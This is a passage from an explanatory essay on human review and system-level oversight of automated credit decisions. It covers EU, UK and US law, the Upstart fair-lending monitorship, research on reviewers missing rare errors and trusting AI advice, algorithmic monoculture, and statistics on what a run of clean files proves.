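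Consumers can ask such a lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give the lender their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell them about these rights. When it refuses an application, it must say so without delay and, if it used automated processing, explain how to contest the result.

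Countries had to apply these rules from November 20, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), so there is almost no experience of them yet. In the directive's preamble, the European Union (2023) says that a lender who refuses credit after consulting a database should tell the consumer the result, which database it was and what categories of data it took into account. An applicant who knows which bureau supplied the report can check it for errors. The preamble also says that a review need not lead to a loan.

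Lenders in the EU must therefore offer human review of consumer loan decisions on request, however good their models become. They can still reduce the number of files that staff review without a request. Small firms have less protection. The directive covers consumers and the GDPR covers individuals, so a sole trader seeking a business loan can use Article 22 of the GDPR, but a limited company cannot.

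### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply to the system instead of the individual decision. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

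Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as lenders, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the systems work, and tell individuals when a system helps make decisions about them. Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. A lender could comply by using a human-on-the-loop arrangement if its overseers could intervene in practice, though five people watching 10,000 decisions would need good tools to do so.

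These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they now start on December 2, 2027, and that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, explains that the original date fell before the technical standards would be finished.

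The AI Act's exemption for existing systems favours lenders who don't change their models. A scorecard introduced in 2026 could stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years, while a more accurate replacement launched in 2028 would have to comply with them. Lenders who retrain their models will have to work out whether each change is substantial enough to end the exemption. The older system would still be subject to the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, so applicants would keep their right to human intervention even if the AI Act did not require the lender to train the person who intervenes.

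### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has moved closer to a pure system of review on request. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law and drops its general prohibition, except for decisions that rely on sensitive data. A lender no longer has to justify an ordinary automated refusal under one of Article 22's three grounds. It must still tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

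The Act also sets out the test that EU lenders have to infer from SCHUFA. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and the lender must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A British lender that reduces reviews to a formality therefore takes on the extra duties too, but it doesn't risk breaking a general ban.

US federal law requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit reports. But neither that law nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants a general right to have a person reconsider the decision. A US lender could therefore, in principle, run the last stage of the path without offering appeals.

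State law is beginning to change this, since the Colorado law mentioned earlier includes a right to human review. A national lender will have to decide whether to offer review only in Colorado or everywhere. If 2% of the example lender's refusals go to Colorado residents and 5% of those people ask for review, it will get four requests a month. If it offered review nationwide, it would get about 200 a month at the same rate.

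### Better Markets' demands

Better Markets, a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made a submission in August to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee (Better Markets, 2026). Its central demand is that lenders should not use an AI system for underwriting if the system cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. Lenders would have to prove that a system can do this before using it, and could not use the model's complexity as a defence.

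Better Markets believes existing law already requires most of this. In 2023 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance warning lenders not to use its sample checklists of reasons when these did not reflect the real reason for a refusal. The CFPB has since withdrawn the guidance, but Better Markets points out that the duty in the statute remains. It also cites a January 2025 CFPB report as finding that some lenders could not explain their AI scoring models' refusals as the law requires. Better Markets is an advocate and selects its evidence accordingly, but a lender that could not give reasons would be breaking the law however well its model predicted default.

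Better Markets also wants lenders to tell people when AI was materially involved in a decision and give them a workable way to contest errors. Each lender should keep the records needed to reconstruct any decision and put a named person in charge. The lender should be legally liable even if it bought the model from someone else. Better Markets cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot, after the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

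For lenders, Better Markets relies on reasons, a way to contest refusals and clear liability, and does not ask for a person to review each refusal. Its position is therefore compatible with a large reduction in human review, provided the lender keeps a working appeals process. Better Markets is stricter about regulators' own use of AI, where it wants meaningful human control at every consequential stage.

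### Cost, delay and token review

Lenders usually object that human review costs too much, slows decisions and often achieves nothing. The first two objections are much weaker if a person reviews only the refusals that applicants ask to have reviewed, rather than every file. A review that includes the applicant's own evidence might take 45 minutes instead of 20. If 5% of the example lender's 4,000 refused applicants ask for one, the reviews take 150 hours a month, or about one person's time. At $40 an hour, that costs $6,000, compared with $133,000 for reading every file. If 20% ask, the reviews take 600 hours and cost $24,000.

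The estimate is sensitive to how many people ask, and a good notice will raise that number. If every refused applicant asked, the lender would need 3,000 hours, almost as many as full review would take. But a surge of that size would suggest a problem with the model, the data or the notices that the lender would need to know about.

Delay is also a smaller problem when a person reviews decisions only on request, because only applicants who challenge a decision have to wait. For them, a slow review can be as bad as none, since the car they wanted may have been sold by then. A lender that cites speed as a reason for automating should therefore set a short deadline for reviews too.

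The objection about token review is harder to answer, because it also applies to review on request. A reviewer can reopen the file, see the same score and confirm the refusal. Since the Consumer Credit Directive does not require any review to end in a loan, a lender could complete the procedure without reconsidering anything. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, doubts that the directive's safeguards will have more than a limited effect for consumers.

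This is at least as good a reason to organise human review better as it is to drop it, the conclusion lenders sometimes draw. The reviewer can read the applicant's evidence before seeing the score. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result and the time to check a disputed entry with the bureau. The lender can then compare the evidence applicants sent with the reviewers' decisions. If 40 of the 200 people who ask for a review in a month send proof that their data were wrong, and the reviewers change none of those decisions, the review is a formality regardless of the lender's written policy.

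## The case for overseeing the whole system instead of single loans

Even a reviewer with enough time, real authority and the applicant's own evidence sees only one application at a time. Some critics think this makes case review the wrong way to control a credit model, whether the model is new or mature. A reviewer can't tell from one file that a variable lowers approval rates for one racial group, just as they couldn't detect the miscalibrated bureau score described earlier. These critics want lenders to rely instead on system-level oversight by people with the power to change or stop the model.

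Supporters of a step-down would still rely on reviewers while a model is new. On the system-level view, a lender that doesn't trust a new model should improve it or lend less with it.

### What a reviewer and an analyst each see

Suppose the example lender installs software that reads tax returns, and the software takes self-employed applicants' income from the wrong line. Their recorded income is too low, which lowers each applicant's score by 40 points. An applicant who should have scored 620, with a 2.4% probability of default, now scores 580, with a probability of 9.1%, and the lender refuses her. Self-employed people submit 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly applications, and the lender now approves 400 of those 1,000 instead of 550.

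If the lender reviews every file, each of its 24 reviewers gets 417 files a month, including about six of the 150 wrong refusals. Each of the six shows a modest income and a low score, which is a common combination. A reviewer who checks the income against the tax return will find the error but may take it for a one-off mistake. If the lender reviews only scores from 590 to 610, nobody opens the file of the applicant who scored 580.

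An analyst looking at the whole portfolio sees the approval rate fall from 60% to 58.5%, which a small change in the mix of applicants could also cause. The fault becomes obvious only when the analyst separates applicants by type of employment. The approval rate for self-employed applicants has dropped from 55% to 40%, and chance would normally move it by no more than about three points. Repayment data confirm the fault a year later, when about three of 400 self-employed borrowers have defaulted instead of the 12 the model predicted.

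The analyst still doesn't know the cause. New advertising might have attracted weaker applicants, for example. The analyst could find out in about seven hours by comparing 20 refused applications with the tax returns. System-level oversight therefore includes reading some files, but the analyst picks them to answer a question.

| Problem | Reviewer with one file | Analyst with all the decisions |
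|---|---|---|
| Misread income field | A low but plausible income, unless the reviewer checks the tax return | A sudden fall in approvals of self-employed applicants |
| Variable that disadvantages one group | A fact that seems relevant to repayment | A gap in approval rates that narrows when a modeller removes the variable |
| Predicted default rate too low for one region | Nothing unusual | More defaults than predicted, once outcomes are known |
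| Someone else's debt on a credit report | The debt, and the mistake if the applicant disputes it | Nothing |
| Missed payments during an illness that is now over | The missed payments, and the reason if the applicant explains | Nothing |
| Reviewers who override more often for one group | Only the reviewer's own decisions | A gap in override rates |

The last row matters because a lender can test its model thoroughly and still miss what else affects the credit decision. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit drew up from discussions with banks, cautions that tests of a scoring model alone leave out the other rules and human judgments that limit or override it.

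### Green's argument against human-oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green criticizes the reliance on human judgment when each decision is made, which in lending means case review. Most of the examples come from courts, policing and welfare, but Green thinks much of the analysis holds outside government.

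Green's first criticism is that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. In most of the research Green cites, people followed wrong advice from algorithms and rejected good advice, and explanations of the algorithm often increased their trust without improving their accuracy. It is also odd to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Green does cite one exception, where child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many erroneous scores. Field studies of loan officers provide more direct evidence about credit.

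The second criticism applies even if reviewers are good at the work. Green argues that a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe and then takes the blame for its errors. For example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline, even though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

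A lender could do the same with the income fault. If trained employees had signed the 150 refusals, the lender could blame each of them for about six careless decisions. But an executive bought the software, and nobody tested it on self-employed people's tax returns.

Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that it suits the decision, which depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual discretion the decision needs. Where the algorithm is trustworthy and the need for discretion is low, it should make most decisions, and too much human involvement could make them worse. Where the need for discretion is high, people should decide, with help from an algorithm only if it is trustworthy and rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions. A small credit card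 application is close to a pure prediction problem, while a loan to a new business needs more discretion because an officer has to weigh a plan and a few customer contracts.

The agency would also have to show that its proposed human oversight works. Green suggests testing it in experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and monitoring it once the system is in use. The example lender could give its reviewers 200 old loans with known outcomes and plant errors in 20 of the files. If the reviewers found only four of the errors and wrongly reversed 15 sound decisions, the lender would have no basis for listing case review as a safeguard.

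Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Private lenders have no close equivalent, because a board of directors answers to shareholders and bank examiners work largely in confidence.

### The tools of system-level oversight

Independent validation comes first. The Federal Reserve suggests that validators may compare a model with other models when its theory is hard to assess directly. The example lender could run a simple scorecard alongside its machine-learning model and study the applicants on whom they disagree. The comparison reveals a fault only if the models don't share it. If the scorecard took its income figures from the same tax software, it would be wrong about the same people. A scorecard that used bank deposits instead would disagree sharply with the model about the self-employed. The Federal Reserve also asks banks to consider errors in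 common data that could affect several models at once.

Internal auditors check whether the validation and monitoring are rigorous, but generally don't repeat the work. An outside auditor can both check the work and repeat it, and has less reason to protect the people who built the model.

None of these people can protect applicants without the authority to stop the model or get it changed. If the analyst finds the income fault after one month but has to wait two more for a committee to meet, the lender will wrongly refuse another 300 people.

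### Searching for a less discriminatory model

US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which includes using race or a close stand-in for it, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than others. Lenders often measure impact with the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. If the example lender approves 51% of Black applicants and 62% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.82. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally don't have data on applicants' race, so they have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

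A low adverse impact ratio doesn't by itself make the model unlawful under disparate-impact doctrine. If the lender shows a legitimate business need, the model's lawfulness then depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative would also meet that need. Suppose the current model ranks a good borrower above a bad one 78% of the time. A modeller finds another version that does so 77.5% of the time and raises the ratio to 0.91. The lender has to decide whether half a percentage point is too much to give up.

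For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders search for less discriminatory models. Most described removing one variable at a time and retraining the model, a method that one engineer said no longer works. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accepted no loss of performance. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists further standards in use, such as accepting any model that still beats an earlier version of the lender's own system. The law gives little guidance, because courts have asked for "equally effective" alternatives while the US employment regulator has suggested "comparably effective" ones (*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2024).

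One interviewee asked why a firm that lets its model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it should refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A lender that considers such a loss too small to justify retraining has trouble arguing that avoiding it is a business necessity.

The interviews also suggest that a lender can reduce system-level oversight to a formality, just as it can case review. Fair-lending teams usually only advise, and a business executive can reject a fairer model as too costly. Some firms don't let a model's developers see the discrimination test results, so the developers learn that they must change the model but not how. Several interviewees described searches for fairer models meant mainly to produce documents that would satisfy an examiner. The sample left out smaller institutions, where the teams may be weaker still.

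### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a largely automated lending marketplace, let outsiders test its model for more than three years. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report arguing that lenders who used data about applicants' education could disadvantage those from historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, then signed the *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights legal organisation. The law firm Relman Colfax acted as monitor, working with two other firms, Sentrana and BLDS.

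In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, tested whether any variable was useful mainly because it stood in for race, national origin, sex or age. It found no good evidence of this, though its method could not detect stand-ins that a machine-learning model creates by combining variables. The monitor did find significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants. It also found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but these were below the level it had set for further investigation. A joint announcement published by Upstart (2024) described the interest-rate result as a finding of no pricing disparities.

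According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity and said its model was among the fairest available.

The monitor also identified an alternative model that would probably have met Upstart's needs with a smaller gap. By the time the monitor finished its analysis, Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor could only recommend using the same methods on later versions. An outside audit that takes months will often have this problem with a lender that retrains its model frequently.

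Upstart accepted most of the recommendations. It improved its tests for disparate impact, which it runs before each model update, and agreed to look for alternatives whenever the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.90. Before the monitoring began, it had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores.

The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. The monitor estimated a range of likely performance for the existing model and accepted any alternative within it. Upstart compared the two models directly and estimated the uncertainty in the difference. If the existing model ranks borrowers correctly 78% of the time, with a range from 77% to 79%, an alternative at 77.5% passes the monitor's test. But if both models score the same borrowers, Upstart might measure the half-point loss to within 0.2 points and reject the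 alternative.

Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether an alternative is less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the loss of accuracy matters. The monitor had some useful evidence on that point, because its alternative was almost indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default alone. But Upstart's model also had to predict early repayment, and Upstart argued that the investors and lenders who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor conceded that a court might adopt a stricter test than its own.

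The monitorship ended on March 27, 2024, with this question unresolved. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists a fairer model be equally accurate will rarely adopt one, and that its tests could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor had not verified. The monitor had measured a gap that nobody could have found by reading loan files one at a time, but it could not make Upstart accept its standard for closing the gap.

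US lenders now have less legal reason to look for such gaps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, and the change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. BLDS and other plaintiffs are challenging the amendment in that lawsuit, and written arguments will continue until January 2027. The Legal Defense Fund represents the plaintiffs in a second lawsuit, filed in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

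A lawyer told Black and colleagues that the lawyer's firm would not review its models for discrimination at all if there were no legal risk. A lender that dismisses its reviewers and promises better testing instead could later drop the testing too, and the risk of a federal penalty is now lower.

### Individual injustice and unusual facts

A lender can pass every test of its portfolio and still treat one person badly. Suppose 20 fishing-boat workers apply each month, and the model misjudges their seasonal income. The lender approves eight of them when it should approve 11. Chance alone would produce a result that low about one month in eight, so an analyst would have little reason to investigate, even if the lender tracked fishing-boat workers separately. An applicant who missed payments during an illness may not belong to any group that an analyst could track.

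Supporters of system-level oversight answer that appeals can handle these cases. Green is sceptical of human review after a decision is made, because people must ask for it after the decision has harmed them, the remedy can be slow, and reviewers tend to make poor changes to an algorithm's decisions.

The last of these doubts applies to only some credit appeals. If an applicant proves that a debt isn't hers, the reviewer can correct the record and let the model score her again, without judging the model's prediction. An explanation about a past illness does call for judgment, which the lender can check later by comparing default rates on loans approved on appeal with those on other loans.

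Appeals can also alert the analyst to a wider fault. If half of the 150 self-employed applicants notice the wrong income on their refusal notices and appeal, the lender will receive 75 appeals about the same field in a month. If the appeals team only corrects each file, it will get another 75 the next month, so the lender has to pass the appeals to the people responsible for the model.

Even if nobody appealed, the 10% sample of refusals suggested earlier would include about 15 of the 150 misread applications each month. Finding the same mistake in 15 files would give the lender good reason to look for the other 135.

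## The case for watching a successful model more closely

Sampling refusals would expose the misread income field only if reviewers noticed it, and they might not after years in which almost every file was in order. This is the main worry of people who want lenders to watch a model more closely as its record improves. They also expect that staff will lose the skill to decide without the model, that lenders will use a trusted model for new products and applicants, and that each fault will affect more people as lending grows.

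In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where operators had to supervise an automatic controller that did the job better than they could. Bainbridge argued that operators would not monitor the controller effectively once it had run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log would not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a loan reviewer who has to type a reason for agreeing with the model can do so without much thought.

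### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms from women with cancer and 50 from women without it into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

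A particular kind of error can be far rarer than errors in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players looking for illegal items in a game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At the example lender, an error affecting 0.15% of applications would occur 15 times a month, so each of the 24 reviewers would see it less than once a month on average.

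Researchers disagree about the cause. Fleck (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, which people could correct if allowed to change their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, regularly asked 60 people whether they were thinking about something else, and attributed most of the effect to mind wandering. A lender could deal with hasty answers cheaply by letting reviewers reopen a file before the decision takes effect. Mind wandering is harder to fix. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before answering. A minimum reading time for each loan file might therefore not help much.

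The research used images, so it applies best to mistakes that reviewers can see in a loan file, such as a wrong income figure, and not to future defaults, which nobody can see there. A higher miss rate can also mean fewer missed errors if errors are rare. In 1,000 searches at the 2005 rates, people miss 35 targets when 500 are present and three when ten are present. A lender is therefore still better off with a model that makes few mistakes, even if its reviewers are inattentive.

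The danger comes when an accurate model suddenly goes wrong. Suppose the lender's reviewers check the income in every file against tax returns. If they miss 7% of visible errors, 10 or 11 of the 150 wrong refusals get past them in the first month. If years of clean files have raised their miss rate to 30%, 45 wrong refusals get past them.

### Experiments with AI advice

Reviewers who see a model's recommendation may also miss its errors because they don't notice that the model has got worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds with help from an AI system. They told the participants that the system was 96% accurate. Its real accuracy fell over four sets of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero.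 The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported unprompted that the system had got worse, and 37.5% did when asked directly.

Half of the participants had to make their own judgment before they saw the AI's. In the last of the four sets, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers had not got worse over the four sets, so they still had the skill but abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. A lender whose reviewers read an applicant's evidence before seeing the score should test whether the order makes any difference.

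In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up 27 radiologists' trust by giving them correct suggestions on ten mammograms, then gave them wrong ones on 12 of the next 40. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the drop in accuracy.

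People tend to follow good automated advice more often than bad. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with an automated aid that recommended manoeuvres, participants followed 75.3% of its right recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones. People can also make better decisions with AI while failing to catch many of its mistakes. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers' score for distinguishing normal from abnormal findings rose from 68.9% to 90.0% with AI help, yet when the AI missed an abnormality, they went along with it 70% of the time.

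Other researchers have planted errors in AI output and counted how many of them people caught. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. If 1% of the example lender's 10,000 files contained an error, reviewers with those rates would catch 44 of the 100 errors and object to 990 sound decisions.

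### Losing the skill to decide alone

Bainbridge pointed out that people find knowledge harder to recall when they rarely use it. The first supervisors of automated plants had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that later generations would lack those skills. A lender could face the same problem when the loan officers who used to judge whole files retire. The problem matters most if the lender is counting on people to take over when the model fails.

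The evidence from medicine is mixed. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues found that after doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies, their rate of detecting precancerous growths in those done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the fall.

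*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It found no significant loss of skill. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI and 27.2% after it. However, each doctor used the AI for only 69 to 312 procedures, which may be too few to show what happens over several years.

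### New uses and larger numbers

Lenders are also tempted to use a successful model where the model has no track record, as OCC examiners saw banks do in the 1990s. Suppose the example lender starts using its consumer model for sole traders, and makes 900 of these loans a month on top of its usual 6,000. The model predicts 27 defaults among them, but there are 54. Across all 6,900 loans, the lender sees 234 defaults instead of the predicted 207. Chance alone would produce an excess that large in about one month in 30, so an analyst might not investigate.

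The error is unmistakable in the results for sole traders alone. But by the time the first month's loans complete their 12-month outcome window, the lender will have made 10,800 loans to sole traders. The 324 extra defaults will cost it $972,000, at $3,000 per default.

Lowering the cutoff is a less obvious way to extend a model's use. If a lender drops its cutoff from 600 to 580, it will start lending to people it used to refuse, and the model's track record includes almost none of them.

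Growth can increase the number of wrong decisions even if the lender keeps to the same product. With 40,000 applications a month instead of 10,000, the misread tax returns would cause 600 wrong refusals a month instead of 150. A model that makes errors half as often but decides four times as many cases will make twice as many wrong decisions.

Analysts can detect smaller faults as the number of applicants grows, because the approval rate varies less by chance. It varies by about three percentage points among 1,000 self-employed applicants, but by only about 1.5 among 4,000.

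### The same refusal at every lender

An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can usually try another. That helps less if the lenders rely on the same model or bureau data. Suppose each of four lenders wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in 50. If their errors are independent, all four will refuse only one such applicant in 6.25 million. If they use the same model, data and cutoff, all four will refuse the same one in 50.

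Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes it partly to few organisations having the resources to build their own systems, and lists lending among the fields where it is increasingly common. The paper also cites Creel and Hellman's argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if overall accuracy is high.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even one that is more accurate for each of them alone. If one lender misjudges a good borrower, a second lender using the same model will repeat the mistake, whereas one with different data may recognise that the borrower is good.

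The best measurements come from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that, among applicants screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics, 10% of those who applied for four positions were unsuccessful in all four. Very few people applied to different employers that used exactly the same model, so complete monoculture had little effect in these data.

The researchers compared how often applicants were rejected everywhere with how often this would happen if each rejection were statistically independent of the others. For four lenders that each refuse 40% of applicants, that baseline would be 2.6%. A higher observed rate would not prove that the lenders shared an error, because four separate models would all refuse someone with serious arrears.

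*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and finds the loss of information a stronger objection. A shared model may also make fewer mistakes in total. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to four lenders. If the lenders use separate models that each wrongly refuse one in 20, there will be 200 wrong refusals, but almost everyone will get a loan somewhere. If they share a better model that wrongly refuses one in 50, there will be only 80 wrong refusals, but all four lenders will refuse the same 20 people. No lender could discover this from its own files, so a supervisor or credit bureau would have to compare refusals across lenders.

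### Planted errors and deliberate practice

None of this is a good reason to send more files to the same reviewers, who would mostly be reading more correct decisions. Adding a second and third reader may not help either. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous blood cells when only 10% of the images showed one. Taking the majority view of several students made the miss rate higher. If each of three reviewers independently has a probability p of catching an error, then:

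probability that a majority catches it = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers work independently and each has the same chance, below one half, of catching an error, a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer would. For example, if each reviewer catches 30% of errors, the majority catches about 22%. The lender could instead act whenever any one reviewer objects, but it would then have to deal with all three reviewers' false alarms.

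The evidence better supports system-level oversight. Schlicker and colleagues thought that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools might be better able than busy physicians to find malfunctions. Automatic alerts don't depend on anyone staying attentive, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. A lender can check its alerts by feeding faulty data into a test copy of the system.

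A lender can also plant test files with known errors among the real ones, as airports project fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray images. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. The students found it more often when the researchers added 50 displays that contained the letter or, for half of the group, a mix of displays with and without it, and gave feedback on each. In a second experiment with two targets, people got no better at finding a target that the researchers never planted. So reviewers who see only planted income errors may get no better at noticing when a file includes someone else's debt.

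Matching that ratio of one test to five real cases would add a lot of work. Five reviewers who together read 1,910 files a month would need 382 test files a month, which would take them about 127 hours. Reading 40 test files a month would take about 13 hours. Over a year, that would let the lender measure the share of errors the reviewers catch to within about five percentage points, but so few tests might not keep them alert.

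The lender should also count how often reviewers reverse sound decisions. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%. Participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Bainbridge warned against making an automatic system fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A lender can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some files are tests and identifying each test file after they have decided it.

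Bainbridge suggested maintaining operators' skills through a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Each of the five reviewers could decide 20 old applications a month without seeing the score, then learn how the approved loans turned out. This would take about 33 hours a month in total. The lender may be reluctant to pay for practice that seldom seems necessary, but Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might require the greatest investment in training.

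### Whether an old model is still safer than a new one

Supporters of a step-down can reply that a stable, well-understood model carries less uncertainty than a new one. By its third year, staff have dealt with the missing fields and mistyped codes, and appeals have shown which applicants it tends to misjudge. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a model becomes more likely to fail as it succeeds. But the case for closer watching can rest on a weaker claim, that a fault may last longer and reach more people:

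expected wrong decisions a year = chance of a serious fault that year × months before anyone notices × wrong decisions a month

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a fault like the misread tax returns, which would cause 150 wrong decisions a month, and staff would notice it within a month. The expected number of wrong decisions is 10% × 1 × 150, or 15. A mature model might have only a 4% chance of such a fault. But if the lender has grown to 40,000 applications a month, the fault would cause 600 wrong decisions a month. If staff also take three months to notice it, the expected number is 4% × 3 × 600, or 72. Alerts that catch the fault in two weeks would reduce this to 12. If the lender hasn't grown and staff still notice faults within a month, the expected number is six, so the mature model is safer than the new one.

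## How much a good track record proves

A mature model is safer than a new one only if it is less likely to have a serious fault. The lender has to judge that from how past loans turned out and what reviewers have found in the files. Both can look good for years while a serious fault remains possible.

### What a run of clean files proves

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of n files and find no serious errors, such as a refusal based on someone else's debt. If the true share of files with a serious error is p, the chance of drawing n clean files is (1 − p)^n. The lender wants the highest value of p that could plausibly have produced a clean sample, so it sets that chance at 5%:

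(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If a lender checks n files and finds no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate, p, is given by (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean files, the lender can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. At 10,000 applications a month, a 1% error rate would still mean 100 serious errors a month. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the lender needs 3,000 clean files.

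If reviewers find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3/n. The rule also holds only if they notice every serious error in the files they read. If they miss 30%, as people did when searching for rare targets, 300 clean files count as only 210, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.4%.

The lender can also ask how likely a sample is to include a fault that does exist:

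chance of sampling at least one affected file = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table assumes a fault in 0.5% of files.

| Monthly sample | Files read | Chance of at least one affected file in a month | Months needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
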